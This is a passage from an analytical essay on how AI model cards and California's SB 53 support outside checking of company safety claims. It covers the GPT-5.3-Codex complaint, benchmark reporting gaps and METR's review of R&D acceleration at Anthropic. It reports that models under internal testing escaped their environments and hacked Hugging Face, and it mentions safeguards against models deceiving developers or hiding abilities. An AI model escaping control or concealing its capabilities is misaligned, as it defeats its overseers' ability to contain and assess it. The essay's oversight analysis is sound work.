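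The required content is narrow, however. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the law defines catastrophic risk as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from expert-level help with weapons, from a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or from a model evading control. A company could comply without publishing anything about social bias, false medical advice or most ordinary jailbreaks. The law doesn't require Mitchell and colleagues' results by age, gender and skin type either.

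### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The law's first public test came within weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published the card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI treated the model as its first with "High" ability in cybersecurity, saying that it had no definitive proof of this but could not rule it out. The model solved 80% of the scenarios in a simulated network attack, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

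The Midas Project alleged that this rating should have triggered another set of safeguards under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, against a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging research or hiding its abilities. It argued that OpenAI had released the model without them and so had broken SB 53, which requires companies to follow their own frameworks.

In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that readers could take it to require the safeguards whenever the company used a "High"-rated model internally. It said it had meant to require them only if the model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

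The argument depends on a judgement that OpenAI could not make reliably. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and no settled threshold, so it had used substitute tests and the opinion of internal experts.

Other results in the card are mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI described the network-attack results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". But in a separate test by Irregular, a security company, the model solved none of the multi-stage attack challenges.

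OpenAI also wrote that it reviewed internal use only afterwards, and that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. If the Midas Project's reading of the framework is correct, OpenAI's description suggests that it fell short of the framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. Gallagher reports that Adler and Mowshowitz also disagreed with OpenAI on this point.

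The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan (2026) asked about the complaint for *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. After the White House published its proposals for federal AI law on 20 March, Gallagher reported no ruling and noted that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a release.

OpenAI's critics found much of the evidence for their complaint in the card, which shows one use of a detailed card. The complaint also shows a risk in letting a card serve as a legal document, because OpenAI used the card to explain what its safety rules meant when it released a model covered by those rules.

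### How well has the law worked?

SB 53 largely lets companies write the rules it holds them to. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the legal minimum as adopting a safety plan of one's choice, being honest about it and not violating it. Companies may change their plans, so they can avoid a violation by promising less.

Gallagher argues that Anthropic did this. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. The framework sets out levels of risk but no binding safeguards. The more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that the old thresholds had created great pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities,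 but he did not believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued that the law's flexibility is a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to set the best safety practices. This argument is stronger for letting companies choose their tests than for leaving the results unchecked. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The fines are also small. Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in spring 2026, by Gallagher's figures, so it would have earned the maximum penalty for one violation in under half an hour.

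In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, SB 53 did not require the companies to disclose any of these incidents, and OpenAI had revealed its own voluntarily. A card would not have disclosed them at the time, because companies publish cards when they release a model.

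In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It had lobbied against the law a year earlier. One expert told Fortune that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. The gap in the law exists whatever OpenAI's motive. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the failure to cover the OpenAI hack a mistake.

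The fullest study of the law so far, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is mainly a guide to carrying it out. The study describes a system in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check what they say. A year after the law passed, Singer and colleagues were still advising California on which companies it should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. They called the law a critical first step but said the state needed stronger arrangements for evaluating models and enough information about serious incidents. One member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on the study, has joined OpenAI.

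New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for signatories to follow a safety framework and report on their models. They send the full model report to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only if needed to assess or reduce serious risks. The office may therefore see safety evidence that never appears in a public card.

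## Can an outsider check a company's safety claims from its card?

To check a test result, a reader needs to know what the test contained, how the company ran it and what score would have counted as dangerous. Cards seldom give all of this, even for tests of the most serious risks. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) looked at how three reports from spring 2025 described their chemical and biological tests: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

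The researchers compared them with STREAM, a checklist they had helped write with advice from experts in government, universities and AI companies. STREAM applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method. Its criteria cover details such as the number of questions, the exact version of the model and the scores of human experts. For most of the tests, two of the researchers judged each criterion separately before all three agreed on a verdict, and they invited the companies to object.

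Together, the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria in part or in full, and none met the other seven. That total takes the best result from any report on each criterion, so a reader of any single report got much less. OpenAI's account of a test on laboratory protocols met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, while Google's report met no more than 5 of 19 for any test.

Some of the gaps would have been easy to fill. Google gave margins of error for its virology test but no scores for human experts, and OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Google's readers could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat earlier Gemini models, but not whether it was good enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model outscored the experts on three tests and possibly matched them on the other three. The virology experts had taken a harder version of the test, which makes that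 comparison unfair to them, but comparing the model with experts is still far more informative than comparing it with older Geminis.

No report met seven of the criteria, including some of the most important. No company printed a sample question or fully described how it got the best performance out of its model. Prompts, tools, repeated attempts and extra computing time can all raise a score, so a test that makes little use of them can make a model look less dangerous than it is. The companies also didn't specify which results would have changed their overall conclusions. Anthropic gave thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how they would combine to produce a higher risk rating. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the Claude Mythos 5.2 card a year and a half later.

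The study covers only three reports, all older than the checklist, and Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were unusually detailed. It also leaves out red teaming and trials with human participants. It cannot show how good the cards of 2026 are, and the researchers had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

### How much can the test settings matter?

The o3 report included SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version with a single right answer to each question. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggests that o3 was no better at this kind of problem.

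SecureBio later ran both models on the form of the test it recommends, which is considerably harder because the model has to identify all the correct answers. o3 scored 44%, about a quarter higher than o1's 35%. The models probably tied on the easier form because both had already reached the highest score it could usefully measure.

SecureBio published its advice after the o3 report, so OpenAI had not ignored it. OpenAI also stated in the report which form it had used. But few readers would have guessed that the choice could hide an improvement. OpenAI handled another test better, explaining clearly that it had replaced the multiple-choice answers with open-ended ones.

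The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Like OpenAI, Google used the easier form of the virology test, while Anthropic used the harder one for Claude 4, so the three companies' scores are not directly comparable. In SecureBio's results, o3 scored 15 points lower on the recommended version than on OpenAI's, though the questions also differed slightly. Companies also use tests that nobody else can run, such as Anthropic's set of 33 questions on biological weapons. Anyone ranking models from their cards needs to check the test settings first, but the cards often do not describe them well enough.

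### What can outsiders test for themselves?

An outsider who distrusts a card can sometimes repeat the company's tests. Outsiders often do this for bias and other social harms. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, surveys such evaluations. It covers 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties.

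The researchers scored each source from 0 to 3 on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content (such as hate speech), unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A source got 0 for not mentioning a subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result.

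Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party papers 2.64. Part of that gap is probably because the researchers searched for third-party papers by subject. A paper on bias was included because it tested for bias, whereas a developer's report got 0 for each subject it skipped. The scores also measure detail, not quality, so a badly designed test can get a 3 if the developer describes it fully.

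Among the largest companies, Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Anthropic now writes the longest cards, but its reports up to 2025 had the least detail of the four on these seven subjects.

Environmental reporting has almost disappeared. Its average score fell from 2.25 for the study's four models from the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven from the third quarter of 2025. The score for reporting on bias fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, then recovered to 1.09 in the third. That recovery helped lift the average across all seven subjects from 0.28 to 0.66, but eleven models are too few to establish a new trend. The quarterly figures also mix different companies. Meta's record is clearer evidence of a decline, because the company reported bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study.

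Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and non-profit developers about the reasons. One said of bias that "it's something we downplay", citing the political climate. Another said companies did not want to look bad on the environment and "just don't report anything". The first also said companies often run such tests only if they help sell the product, affect business results or satisfy a regulation. Ten anonymous interviews cannot establish how common these motives are. But the motives fit the pattern for environmental impact, which developers had shown in 2022 that they could report.

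When a company reports too little about bias, third parties can test for it by questioning the model themselves. But they need the company's figures to learn how much electricity it used in training or what it paid its data labellers. Only 8% of the developers' reports covered that labour.

### Are companies disclosing less than before?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models, from training data sources to how people use the models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in Wan, Klyman and colleagues' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

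The scores behind the 18-point fall are not directly comparable, because the researchers rewrote many of the 100 indicators for 2025 and added new ones on how companies acquire data, monitor their models and track their use. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and xAI tied for the lowest score with 14 points.

Comparing only the companies scored in both years removes the effect of the newcomers. Amazon fell by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. The new indicators could easily account for the small falls, but they are a poor explanation for Meta's, since Amazon and Google faced the same indicators and fell only slightly. Mistral's fall may partly reflect a lack of cooperation. The researchers had to gather the information themselves for Mistral and five other companies, and companies that prepared their own reports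 scored considerably higher.

AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. IBM, however, scored 95, so a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business.

Wan and colleagues found that companies published plenty of test results, but often too little about their methods for outsiders to reproduce the results. None of the companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A model trained on the test questions can score well from memory, and readers can't tell this from the score.

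### Has AI doubled the pace of research at Anthropic?

Some claims in a card are about the company itself, and an outsider could not check them by testing the model, however detailed the card was. For example, in the Claude Opus 5.5 card of 22 September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had found no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its AI development. Such a doubling is a threshold in the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

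Anthropic added that external testing had produced consistent findings. But METR, which tested the model before release, cautioned that it had not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

Six weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic had given it access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimated that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data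 gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

| | Opus 5.5 card | METR's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 September 2026 | 5 November 2026, after work that ended on 29 October |
| What it measures | The pace of development, by Anthropic's internal measures | Improvement on well-specified tasks |
| Earlier rate for comparison | Under the safety framework, the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | The rate from March 2024 to October 2025 |
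| AI's part | Counts only acceleration due to AI | Counts all acceleration, of which AI caused perhaps 80% |
| Result | No sustained doubling | About twice as fast, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |

The two statements do not contradict each other if read literally. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR's estimate is too uncertain for the difference between 1.8 and 2 to mean much. The two documents still give different impressions, and their dates do not explain why, since most of the year that METR measured came before the card.

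The framework's wording makes Anthropic's position harder to defend. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and the speed-up is plausibly attributable to AI automating research rather than, say, more computing power. AI need not account for the whole doubling. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from its public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That week, Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met it, based on what it expected from future models.

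Anthropic had known for months that the speed-up from AI was close to a doubling. In the public version of its August Risk Report, it described the speed-up as significant but less than a doubling. METR also saw the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just under two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

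METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might have crossed the early-warning threshold. METR and Anthropic therefore disagreed mainly about how much warning Anthropic gave its readers, and less about how dangerous the models were.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the Opus 5.5 card had already implied a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. But a sceptic who had data only from released models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and not a lasting change of pace. Outsiders did not have the data on unreleased models that undermined this argument.

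An earlier review by METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February Risk Report. In that report, Anthropic rated the risk from AI automating research as very low, based partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests, but would probably have rejected it based on the report alone.

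### Why do companies withhold detail?

METR's November assessment is itself hard to check. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said these details could help other developers speed up their own work. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, such as estimates of algorithmic progress, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

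This was still an improvement on the terms of an earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In the later assessment, though, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR acknowledged it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

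Anthropic's reason deserves some weight. If the details would help competitors move faster, publishing them could add to the risk that METR was assessing. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but wanted Congress to obtain the full version. A legislature or regulator could check the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

Companies may also withhold details for fear of misuse. Meta worried in 2022 that a detailed card might help someone attack its systems, and publishing the questions from a weapons test could also teach readers something harmful. Reed and colleagues suspect that such concerns kept sample questions out of the three reports. They suggest blacking out the most sensitive parts, such as the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI had done in an earlier study. If a company cannot safely publish how it ran a test, they suggest that it show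 the full details to an independent group, which can then publicly confirm that the work was sound. STREAM gives credit for this if the company states its reason for secrecy.

Companies may also fear that published questions will end up in training data and spoil the test. Reed and colleagues reply that one sample question gives away very little. One sample from Anthropic's 33 private questions would have shown whether the model had to recall facts or plan the steps of making a weapon.

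Concerns about misuse, leaked questions and trade secrets are poor reasons for leaving out a margin of error or the published scores of human experts. They also do not explain well why companies do not say which results would have changed their minds. A company might reasonably object that the science is too young for fixed thresholds. Reed and colleagues accept this, and ask only that the company publish, before the tests, a provisional list of worrying results that it could later revise.
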